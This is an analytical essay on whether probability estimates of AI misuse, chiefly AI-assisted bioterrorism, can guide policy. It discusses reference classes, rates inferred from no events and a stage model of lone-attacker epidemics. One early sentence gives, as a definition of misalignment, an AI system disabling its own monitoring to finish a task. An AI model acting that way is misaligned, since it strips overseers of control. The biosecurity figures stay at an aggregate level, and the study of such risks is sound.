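# Are probability estimates of AI misuse too unreliable to guide policy?

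## What the critique says and what it is aimed at

Researchers, forecasters and companies publish estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe. The unreliability critique is the argument that when the catastrophe has no precedent, these estimates are too poorly grounded to guide public policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They were criticizing estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

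Much of current regulation concerns misuse, which is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system, as when a terrorist follows a chatbot's advice on growing a virus. Misalignment, by contrast, is harm from an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, as when a system disables its own monitoring to finish a task. Lawmakers already want assessments of misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's Code of Practice, which asks developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks, and California's SB 53, which is concerned with events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These rules largely leave the method open, so regulators and developers face the practical problem of whether anyone can produce a number worth acting on.

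### The argument in steps

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with a sceptic who asks where a probability estimate came from. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing the evidence.

1. A forecaster has three known ways to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record.
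2. Induction needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which one estimates the frequency of a future event. A car insurer, for example, might use the accidents of drivers in the same city. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as classes for AI extinction, but none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
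3. Deduction needs a trustworthy model. Astronomers have one for asteroids: thousands of small impacts reveal how frequency falls with size, and physics supplies the size that would ruin global agriculture. For AI the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and no comparable model covers them.
4. That leaves subjective probability, a number that states how strongly a person believes that something will happen, such as an analyst's 70% that a government will fall by spring. Without induction or deduction behind it, the number is a guess, and the guesses diverge. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an unusually accurate record on questions that have been resolved, put it at 0.38%.
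5. A good record does not rescue the guess, because skill at calling elections may not carry over to extinction, and because ordinary scoring barely registers a forecaster who exaggerates very rare events.
6. A government that imposes a costly policy owes the public an explanation. These numbers cannot supply one, so they should not justify the policy.

Everything that follows about misuse depends on the second step, the absence of a reference class, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a matter of degree. Coin tosses are at one end of their scale, followed by car accidents, where an estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which records an insurer picks. Political events are further along. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term superforecasting, argues that even a Greek exit from the euro belongs to some class, perhaps failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements.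 Extinction from AI is far beyond that. Placing a cyberattack on a hospital or the release of an engineered virus on this scale requires looking at the evidence.

The argument also has to rule out every way of justifying an estimate. If a forecaster can defend the use of induction for even part of an estimate, the debate moves to the remaining parts. The disagreement in step 4 supports the argument less than the other steps do. An eightfold gap between two medians means that at least one group is badly wrong, but a policy that is justified at 0.38% is also justified at 3%.

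Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule, which some forecasting sites use, also encourages overestimation because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. They mention that there are also reasons for underestimation but find these less persuasive, and they leave them out on the ground that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That principle concerns who must justify a policy and does not establish whether the estimates are too high or too low, so an analyst estimating the risk of bioterrorism would need to consider the reasons for both kinds of error.

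### What Narayanan and Kapoor accept

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities, though their critique is easy to mistake for a denial of this. They say they "largely agree" with *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander argues that percentages are more precise than words. An expert who says a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely" leaves her listeners to work out whether she means 5% or 25%, and space agencies would plan differently for each. He also argues that probability estimates can be reliable enough to use. Samotsvety, a team of highly ranked forecasters, might give a presidential impeachment a 17% chance, and events to which the team assigns 17% happen about 17% of the time. Over the years, an oil trader would do better relying on that figure than on a random one. He suggests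 that anyone who still objects on metaphysical grounds could call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He answers the charge that people offer probabilities in place of reasons by saying that a probability is the result of reasoning. He compares quoting a scientist's 20% to quoting what climatologists believe about warming, and notes that anyone curious can read the arguments. He concedes that people should hold their numbers about AI more lightly than numbers about Mars, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. His own estimate is a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100.

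Part of this defence supports the critique. Alexander compares a fair coin, a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing in which direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has labelled heads and tails at random. The right probability for heads is 50% in each case, though the knowledge behind it differs enormously. A probability therefore does not show how much evidence supports it, and Alexander advises anyone who wants to know to ask. Narayanan and Kapoor ask on behalf of governments and find very little evidence behind estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. The Samotsvety example does not settle this, since the team earned its record on questions that resolve within a few years.

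Narayanan and Kapoor call their remaining objection "empirical". Better evidence could overturn it, though they do not expect any soon. They confine it to public policy, where restrictions on people's freedom need a justification that citizens can accept. They do not object to forecasting as scholarship or as help for a company's own decisions. They welcome forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on a capability test or effects on employment, because those questions resolve often enough for a forecaster to build a track record. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

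### From extinction to misuse

The essay is about extinction, so applying it to misuse extends its argument. The two subjects overlap less than the shared term "AI risk" suggests. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 language models in which 88% of answers gave loss of control over AI as the main cause of extinction and 0% gave malicious use. The models' answers presumably reflect what people have written, so the result roughly indicates what writers on extinction emphasize but is not evidence about the danger itself.

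The extension matters because a critique that held only for extinction would not address the usual argument for restricting open releases of AI models, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a burdensome policy. People who want such restrictions usually cite the danger of attackers. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes graded access to open-weight models, with restrictions where there are credible threats of misuse. Opponents of restrictions also discuss misuse. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treats the biological danger in the dispute over the older model GPT-4 as more hypothetical, and the cyber danger from a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a present reality.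 Governments have restricted closed models for similar reasons. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts how the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos in 2026 and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, both over cyber risks, then lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

Narayanan and Kapoor later extended their argument from existential risk to AI risk in general. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that "AI risk probabilities lack meaningful epistemic foundations", and that there is "no useful reference class nor precise models when it comes to AI risk". They cite their 2024 essay in support, but its evidence concerns extinction, and they do not separately examine attack data or models of misuse. Elsewhere in the paper they treat misalignment and misuse differently.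 They call catastrophic misalignment "(by far)" the most speculative risk they discuss, but write that "the risk of bioweapons is real". They oppose limits on open models chiefly because they think such limits are unenforceable and brittle, and because other defenses, such as screening orders for dangerous biological materials, would work whether or not attackers use AI.

By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had almost entirely dropped probabilities from their argument about misuse. "We agree that AI poses misuse risks," they write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They ask for a stronger justification when a government restricts activity before harm has appeared, especially where less restrictive defences exist. They also accept that limits on access might help for a short time. Someone could agree with all of this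 and still think that somebody has a usable estimate of the risk.

Others have applied the complaint directly to misuse. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni lists the obstacles facing a lone attacker, then asks "what are the risk probabilities?" and how much the US government should spend on so remote a chance. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty about a biological weapon made with AI assistance: "What are the ex ante probabilities of its creation", and what losses would follow? They say analysts not only lack frequencies but cannot even list all the events to which they would like to assign probabilities. They still want estimates, and propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters put probabilities and losses on them. The philosopher David Thorstad made a related objection about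 pandemics in *Exaggerating the risks*, arguing that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, gave too little support for his estimates for either natural or engineered pandemics.

People who build risk models concede part of the critique. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the difficulty of setting thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to a "lack of reliable risk estimates". *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) distinguishes loss of control, which is unprecedented by definition, from AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons design, which depart from existing scenarios. The available evidence also varies by type of misuse. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), cyber modellers can check their figures against breach reports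 and recorded vulnerabilities, but the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks is "effectively zero in the modern era". The critique may therefore hold for engineered epidemics even where it fails for ransomware.

### What goes into a misuse estimate

Risk combines the probability of an event with its severity. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year.

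Estimates of misuse compare two such risks, one with the AI capability in question and one without it. The estimated risk without it is the baseline, and uplift is the increase that AI causes in an attacker's ability or in the resulting risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, puts the baseline chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year. In Righetti's scenario, an AI system that coaches people in laboratory work and attack planning raises the yearly chance to about 1.0% without further safeguards, an uplift of roughly 0.85 percentage points. Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline, a range judged to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, so the upper bound is seventy times the lower.

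Behind figures like these there is usually a stage model, which multiplies the number of possible attackers by the chances of passing each step to a harmful outcome:

Expected harm per year = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × H

Here N is the number of possible attackers, each p is the chance of passing one step given success at all earlier steps, and H is the harm from a completed attack. Suppose 1,000 hackers have the skill for some attack, 1% of them try it in a given year, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected loss is then $10 million a year.

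A stage model can combine the three routes in the critique. The multiplication is deductive, some of the inputs may come from counts of past cases, and judgement fills the gaps. It is therefore more useful to examine the parts of an estimate than to judge the whole number. A reader of any misuse estimate can start by checking which cases it counts, because a count of every attempted biological attack gives a very different frequency from a count of epidemics that terrorists have started.

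Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs to these estimates into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and find weaknesses in each. Tests of a model can indicate that a capability exists without showing how often anyone would use it to do harm. Incident records seldom show what AI contributed. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from specialists. For example, a facilitator might ask ten virologists how often a trained novice would complete a given step. The procedure works poorly when the specialists have no data to calibrate their judgements against. The baseline of attacks without AI is also becoming harder to observe, because fewer attackers will work without it.

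The estimate should support a decision about protective measures. Each measure has a break-even probability, the annual probability of an event above which the measure is worth its cost. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and would entirely prevent a $10 billion loss breaks even at 0.1%. If it cost $1 million a year, it would break even at 0.01%. Righetti's baseline interval is wide, but all of it lies above 0.01%.

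## What past attacks can tell us about unprecedented ones

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability that someone will deliberately start an epidemic next year. If she counted all terrorist attacks, she would find thousands a year. If she counted only attacks with biological agents, she would find about one a year. If she counted only epidemics that terrorists have started, she would find none. If she counted epidemics that people may have started in any way, including through laboratory accidents, she might find one, the influenza of 1977. The event she fears belongs to all these classes, and each has a different frequency.

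Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many treat it as a problem for people who define probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects those who define probability as a degree of belief, at least if they want beliefs to be a sensible guide to action. He separates the question of which class gives an event's true probability from the question of which probability a person should act on. His answer to the first is that every probability is conditional, so an epidemic has one probability if the year is like the last fifty and another if it is like the last five. He concedes that the second remains unsolved.

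The reference class problem affects car insurance as well as epidemics, so it cannot by itself disqualify an estimate. An estimate's reliability depends on how much the results vary between reasonable classes, and whether anyone can find out which class works. An insurer with a million customers can try several groupings and keep the one that best predicts claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* supports this practice, arguing that making many predictions at once helps to reduce the problem, although statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. That limit applies to estimates of a deliberate epidemic, which is an individual case.

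### Where misuse falls on the spectrum

In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale from coin tosses to AI extinction, based on how closely the process that would cause each event resembles the one that caused past cases. Different kinds of misuse fall at widely different points on this scale.

Ransomware and online fraud are closest to car accidents, because attacks happen daily and criminals reuse methods that work. Many victims don't report attacks, and organizations differ in what they count as an incident. But if only one victim in three reports an attack, the true number is three times the count, and a government can plan around an error of that size. More harmful attacks are rarer, so the counts are much less help in estimating the chance of a cyberattack that would kill thousands.

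Small biological attacks fall further along this range, near geopolitical events. *Going Viral*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, finds 38 biological events among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, or about three every four years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anyone, and a separate list of 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015. Other estimates in the paper range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Much of this tenfold spread probably comes from differing definitions of an incident, since many of the recorded events are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody.

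The best-known cases have little in common apart from the label:

- In 1984 followers of the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella in salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and made about 750 people ill. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, call it one of the largest bioterrorism incidents in US history. It needed few resources and killed no one.
- Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make and spray botulinum toxin. Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million. Its biological attacks failed, plausibly because its equipment was not sterile.
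- The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The man the FBI suspected, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher.

An average over these cases gives a fair estimate of how often someone will attempt or threaten a biological attack, but a poor estimate of how often a capable person will try to kill on a large scale, because hardly any of the cases involved such an attempt.

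There is no confirmed case of terrorists starting an epidemic. Righetti, who counts only transmissible pathogens that cause more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, found none by 2025. Specialists usually explain this by saying that such an attack is technically difficult and that few people try, partly because of the difficulty. A deliberate epidemic is therefore beyond the geopolitical part of the scale, but some way short of AI extinction, because natural epidemics, laboratories that can build viruses and terrorists who want mass casualties all exist, and only their combination would be new. Narayanan and Kapoor later claimed that AI risk has no useful reference class, which is too broad because it includes ransomware, but is roughly right for a deliberate epidemic taken as a whole.

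### Estimating a rate from no events

A record with no events is still evidence about how often they happen. Suppose that nobody has started an epidemic on purpose in 50 years, and that the annual rate has been constant. If the rate were 6%, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be about 5%. Statisticians therefore use 6% as a rough upper bound on the rate. They can find it with a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of years without an event.

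To get a central estimate as well, an analyst needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before she looked at the record. A common choice when she has little to go on is the Jeffreys prior. For counts of events over time it amounts to adding half an event to the total:

Mean annual rate = (number of events + ½) ÷ number of years

With no events in 50 years, the mean estimate is 1% a year. The 90% interval runs from about 0.004% to 3.8%, so the upper end is roughly a thousand times the lower.

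The interval is so wide because any low rate of attack would probably produce a record with no attacks. At 0.1% a year, the chance of 50 years without an attack is 95%. At 0.01%, it is 99.5%. Fifty such years therefore barely help to choose between these rates, though one is ten times the other.

The upper end of the interval is more reliable than the lower end. An analyst who started by treating all rates as equally plausible would get a mean of 2% and an interval from 0.1% to 6%. That change in starting assumption raises the upper end by less than a factor of two but the lower end about twenty-fivefold. The record largely determines the upper end, while the starting assumption determines the lower end and much of the mean. A single event would change the estimate considerably. If the analyst used the Jeffreys prior and counted the 1977 influenza, which Righetti lists as a possible accidental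 release, the mean would rise to 3% and the interval would become proportionally narrower, running from about 0.35% to 7.8%. But she would then be estimating a different risk, because the figure would cover how often people start epidemics by any means, including accidents.

The choice of window also matters. Fifty years is a round number, and one could reasonably count from around 2000 instead, when laboratories were learning to build viruses from synthetic DNA. One might also count only the three or so years in which the public has had capable AI models. The table applies the Jeffreys prior and the rule of three to each window.

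| Years with no event | Mean annual rate | 90% interval | Upper bound from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.004% to 3.8% | 6% |
| 25 | 2% | 0.008% to 7.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.07% to 64% | 100% |

Halving the window doubles the mean, even though nothing has made an attack more likely. The three-year window best matches the conditions of interest, but its upper bound is one attack a year, so it rules out almost no one's estimate. A longer record would have to include years that resemble the present less.

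### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

When large events are missing from the record, an analyst can try to infer their frequency from smaller ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. Clauset and Woodard (2012) did this for terrorism in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the September 11, 2001 attack on New York, and used the remaining data to estimate the probability of an attack of that size, which they set at 2,749 deaths. The next largest attack had killed about 500 people.

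They found that the deadlier attacks roughly follow a power law, with attacks becoming about 25 times rarer each time the death toll multiplies by ten. To allow for chance in the record, they redrew the set of attacks at random thousands of times and refitted the curve each time. The power law gave about a 30% chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 in the 40 years. Two other curves gave 19% and 11%, and a statistical test did not show which of the three fitted best. The estimates were similar when they used only data up to 1998.

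The record of smaller attacks before this one implied that an attack several times worse than any previous one was fairly likely, which is a respectable result for extrapolation. The estimates vary by about a factor of three, but all are high enough to take seriously.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal takes a catalogue of over 13,000 attacks, apparently the same one, and extends the trend line much further, until the death toll reaches the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend holds over about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extrapolation adds another seven. If the line bends down very slightly, the true figure could be a thousand or more times lower. The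 slope has also varied over time, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. titotal chose terrorism because its data are unusually good, and concludes that even good data are unreliable "in the regime which actually matters".

Most misuse falls well short of extinction, and the objection is weaker for smaller attacks. If the probability of an attack with 2,749 deaths is known and the exponent varies over titotal's range, the probability of an attack with 10,000 deaths varies by a factor of about 7. For an attack with 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's central figure for a deliberate epidemic that takes hold, the probability varies by a factor of about 27,000. Extrapolation may therefore be usable for attacks slightly larger than the largest on record, but it soon becomes useless as the number of deaths grows.

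Another reason for doubt is that biological attacks kill in a different way from most attacks in the data. Asteroids of all sizes obey the same physical laws, and Clauset and Woodard suspect that something similar is true of terrorism, with the same processes producing small and large attacks. But their data consist overwhelmingly of attacks with explosives, guns and fire, whose victims have to be close by. An epidemic keeps spreading after the attacker has finished, so its death toll depends on how the virus transmits and how health services respond. A curve fitted to bombings can't show the effect of either. Clauset and Woodard note that biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size, so a separate curve for them would have few points to fit.

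### When attackers, defenders and tools change

All these calculations assume that the process that produced past attacks stays the same. Clauset and Woodard say this is unlikely for terrorism in the long term. The number of deadly attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. When they forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021, their estimates ranged from 4% to 94%, depending mostly on whether they assumed 400 attacks a year or 10,000.

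The frequency of attacks with unconventional weapons has been just as unsteady. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* identifies 353 incidents, an average of about seven a year, but there were 32 in 2016 and three to five a year by 2020–2021. A publicized attack can change the rate. According to *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (1999), the FBI used to open about a dozen investigations a year into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. After Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, terrorist incidents and hoaxes with toxic or infectious agents increased, and the FBI opened 74 such investigations in 1997 and 181 in 1998.

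*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (White, 2013) gives an older example of a misleadingly quiet record. No US president was assassinated before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 who relied on history would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Assassins killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who projected those decades forward would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one. The rule of three would have served the 1864 forecaster better than an estimate of zero. For 75 years without an assassination, it gives an upper bound of 4% a year, or 1.6 deaths in 40 years. Three deaths is nearly double that, but even if the rate were exactly 4%, three or more would occur by chance about one time in five.

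Prevention also affects the record. A database of attacks leaves out plots that the police stopped, so its frequencies reflect past prevention. Clauset and Woodard therefore describe their results as conditional on the prevention efforts of the time. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic could mean that almost nobody wanted one, that those who did lacked the skill, or that somebody stopped them in time. These explanations lead to different forecasts. A government that dropped its controls because nothing had happened could not assume that the old frequency would continue.

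AI is most relevant to the explanation that attackers lacked skill. Aum Shinrikyo had money, staff and a wish to kill, but its biological programme still failed on practical matters such as keeping equipment sterile. If an AI system can talk an amateur through such problems, past attackers failed under conditions that no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is how closely past cases resemble future ones, and that resemblance weakens as AI improves. The 6% bound therefore applies at most to the baseline risk without AI. Even if AI does raise the risk, the historical count cannot show whether it does so by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

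### Counting one stage at a time

An event with no precedent can still contain steps that have happened many times. A lone attacker who wants to start an epidemic has to decide to try, obtain materials, build the virus, avoid the police and release it. People have attempted several of these steps for other purposes, so an analyst can look for a reference class for each.

Righetti uses past cases to estimate the practical side of an attack, meaning everything apart from the laboratory work. A database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons contains 581 attempts, of which 263 succeeded. Among the 130 attempts that involved biological agents, 26 succeeded, or 20%. If those cases were a fair sample, the 90% interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to 26%, far narrower than the thousandfold interval for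 the whole event. They are not quite a fair sample, because successful acquisitions are easier to notice than abandoned ones and the agents were mostly simpler than an engineered virus. On the other hand, ordinary laboratory equipment may be easier to buy than some of the closely monitored substances in the database.

Choosing a reference class for a single input still takes judgement. Righetti also considers plots to assassinate US presidents since the Second World War, of which 2 in 32 at least injured the target, and elaborate high-value heists, of which 18 in 23 succeeded. Depending on the class, the success rate ranges from 6% to 78%. But this thirteenfold difference affects only one input, and an analyst can give reasons for preferring some classes. Presidents have far better protection than suppliers of laboratory equipment, and robbers who pull off famous heists are more competent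 than most terrorists.

The reply works less well for the decision to try. Righetti estimates about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with a science or engineering degree, based on past biological plots by people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could. Comparison with other kinds of violence, including attempts to assassinate presidents, suggests a rate ten times higher, at 0.1. The public record of plots is also incomplete. About eight US incidents with ricin, a poison from castor beans, have become public this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it, at least thirty times the public figure. Violent intentions also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s.

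Counting past events separately for each stage of an attack makes the estimate easier to criticize, because a reader can object to using heists for one stage without rejecting the rest. Where a stage has no good class of past events to count, someone still has to estimate its probability by judgement.

For the whole event, a deliberate epidemic, the count can be used to check models of the past. If a model put the annual chance without AI at 10%, the odds against 50 years with no such epidemic would be about 150 to 1, which would be a reason to doubt the model. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% passes this check easily, but so would 0.015% or 0.0015%. The rule of three would bring the upper bound down to 0.15% only after 2,000 years without an attack. Counting alone can therefore show that the baseline has probably been below a few per cent a year, but it cannot provide a useful central estimate.

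## How a bioterrorism estimate is built from its inputs

Anyone who wants a central estimate for a deliberate epidemic has to build it from several inputs. Righetti builds one for attacks in which a single person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He leaves out states, larger organizations and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person. He concentrates on amateurs acting alone because better-resourced groups may already be able to carry out such an attack, in which case AI would increase their chances less.

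### The six inputs

His stage model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory ability × practical success × attempts × spread × deaths

- People: those with enough money to try, sorted by education.
- Laboratory ability: the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- Practical success: the share of those who would also manage everything else, such as obtaining supplies and avoiding the police.
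- Attempts: how many per million set out to do it in a given year, where an attempt means at least a month of effort.
- Spread: the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.
- Deaths: the average toll if it does.

Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. He then repeats the estimates for a future in which AI systems have passed two tests. The first is passed if a randomised trial finds that AI help raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months by ten percentage points. The second is passed if judges from the national security community give the attack plans that graduates write with AI help an average of 7 out of 9. His estimate of a 1.0% annual risk assumes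 that AI has passed both tests, and he does not forecast when it will.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory ability | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Practical success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Spread | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

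The arrows mark the inputs that change with AI. Practical success stays the same, even though one of the tests concerns planning, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower average competence of the extra people who now get through the laboratory stage.

The percentages in the third row are success rates, although Righetti's summary tables label them as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". They are 67% for biology PhDs and 26% or 33% for everyone else, so the label would mean that the police stop most of the biologists and miss most of the amateurs. Righetti derives them as success rates in the section on this input, and using them that way gives about 98,000 people capable of the attack, close to his published 89,000. Following the label literally would give about 230,000.

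With the row read correctly, the central values give the following.

| Group | Capable people, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | Annual chance, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 19,500 | 39,000 | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Others | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.005% | 0.21% |
| Total | 97,500 | 1.1 million | 0.15% | 1.1% |

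Righetti calculated intervals by running 100,000 simulations, each drawing every input at random from its range. The 0.15% baseline has an interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. With AI, the annual chance is about 1.0%, with an interval of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. His report's web summary gives different figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths a year, so anyone quoting the estimate should say which version they used.

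Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, nearly twice the published 2,000. The 2.5 million is an average, raised by a few very large epidemics, whereas the 2,000 is the median of the simulations.

### What supports each input

The table sorts the six inputs by whether they rest on a count, an experiment, an inference from analogous cases, or someone's judgement. It also shows Righetti's own grade for the available evidence on each input. The intervals are for biology PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk.

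| Input | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end | Support | Righetti's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 | Counted, then extrapolated | High |
| Laboratory ability | 5% to 50% | 10 | Judged, though an experiment could measure it | Low |
| Practical success | 40% to 100% | 2.5 | Inferred from other crimes, then adjusted | Medium |
| Attempts per million | 0.03 to 3 | 100 | Judged, with loose analogies | Low |
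| Spread | 10% to 40% | 4 | Judged, largely from private conversations | Low |
| Deaths | 0.1 to 10 million | 100 | Inferred from natural epidemics | High |

The number of people is the best-supported input. American universities award roughly 3,000 biology doctorates and 440,000 science bachelor's degrees each year, according to national statistics. Righetti must also judge how many degree holders could afford a laboratory, and he multiplies the American total by about four to cover the world. The result could well be off by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of a hundred.

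None of the inputs came from an experiment. Laboratory ability is the obvious one to test, but when Righetti wrote, he knew of no public study of how well non-experts do such work. A trial has since put novices in a laboratory. In an earlier assessment, twelve specialists gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. A survey that Righetti helped to run implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. The survey figures depend on how long would-be attackers keep trying, because most of the predicted success among graduates comes from people who put in at least a year. Righetti assumed that of those who work for a month, about a third are still going after three months and 8% after a year. He based this on past plots and the survey, and checked it against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

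This assumption also affects the AI scenario, which is defined by a trial in which participants work for three months in a proper laboratory with a budget of $100,000 and a financial reward for success. The model applies the trial's ten-percentage-point gain to every science graduate who might attempt an attack, including the two-thirds who would give up before three months. If only those who persisted gained the ten points, graduates' laboratory ability would rise to about 4% instead of 11%, and the annual risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The true effect could lie in between, since people who worked for longer than three months might gain more, and others might persist if they had good advice.

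Past heists, assassination plots and weapons cases suggest that an average novice has about a 20% chance of practical success. Righetti adjusts this upwards, reasoning that anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably unusually capable. The adjustment guards against a common mistake with stage models, which is to assume that an average person attempts each step and so multiply the estimate down to almost zero. He writes that he raises the novice figure to 50%, but his tables use 26% or 33%. Using 50% would raise the baseline only slightly, to 0.19%, but would nearly double the risk with AI, to 2.0%.

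The probability of spread has the weakest public support of the model's inputs. Righetti multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists by a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely. The result is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He withholds the details because they are sensitive. When the survey asked whether such a virus exists, both specialists and superforecasters split into two camps, one near yes and the other near no, and he gave their answers little weight. His interval of 10% to 40% includes neither camp's answers. It is among the narrowest in the model, although he rates the evidence for it as low.

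The estimated death toll of an epidemic is based on records of natural epidemics since 1600. These records are real counts, but applying them to a deliberate release is an inference. The average also depends heavily on the largest epidemics. Most of the sources compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, which falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

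### The rate of attempts

The baseline depends most on how often biology PhDs would attempt an attack. Righetti puts this at 0.3 per million a year, ten times the rate for science graduates. He reasons that biologists know the option exists, and that people are more willing to try something they expect to succeed at. He also mentions Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters. Four of his reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become violent extremists, while two argued the opposite. If biology PhDs made attempts at the same rate as science graduates, the baseline would fall from 0.15% to about 0.05%.

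The rate for graduates is also uncertain, partly because of what looks like an arithmetic slip. Righetti bases it mainly on the rates of past biological plots (0.01 attempts per million people a year) and plots to assassinate American presidents (0.1). The main text gets the second figure by dividing 32 plots by 400 million person-years. An appendix instead divides them by about 175 million American adults over the whole period since the Second World War, which gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million people a year. The appendix is right, so the main text's figure is about 40 times too high.

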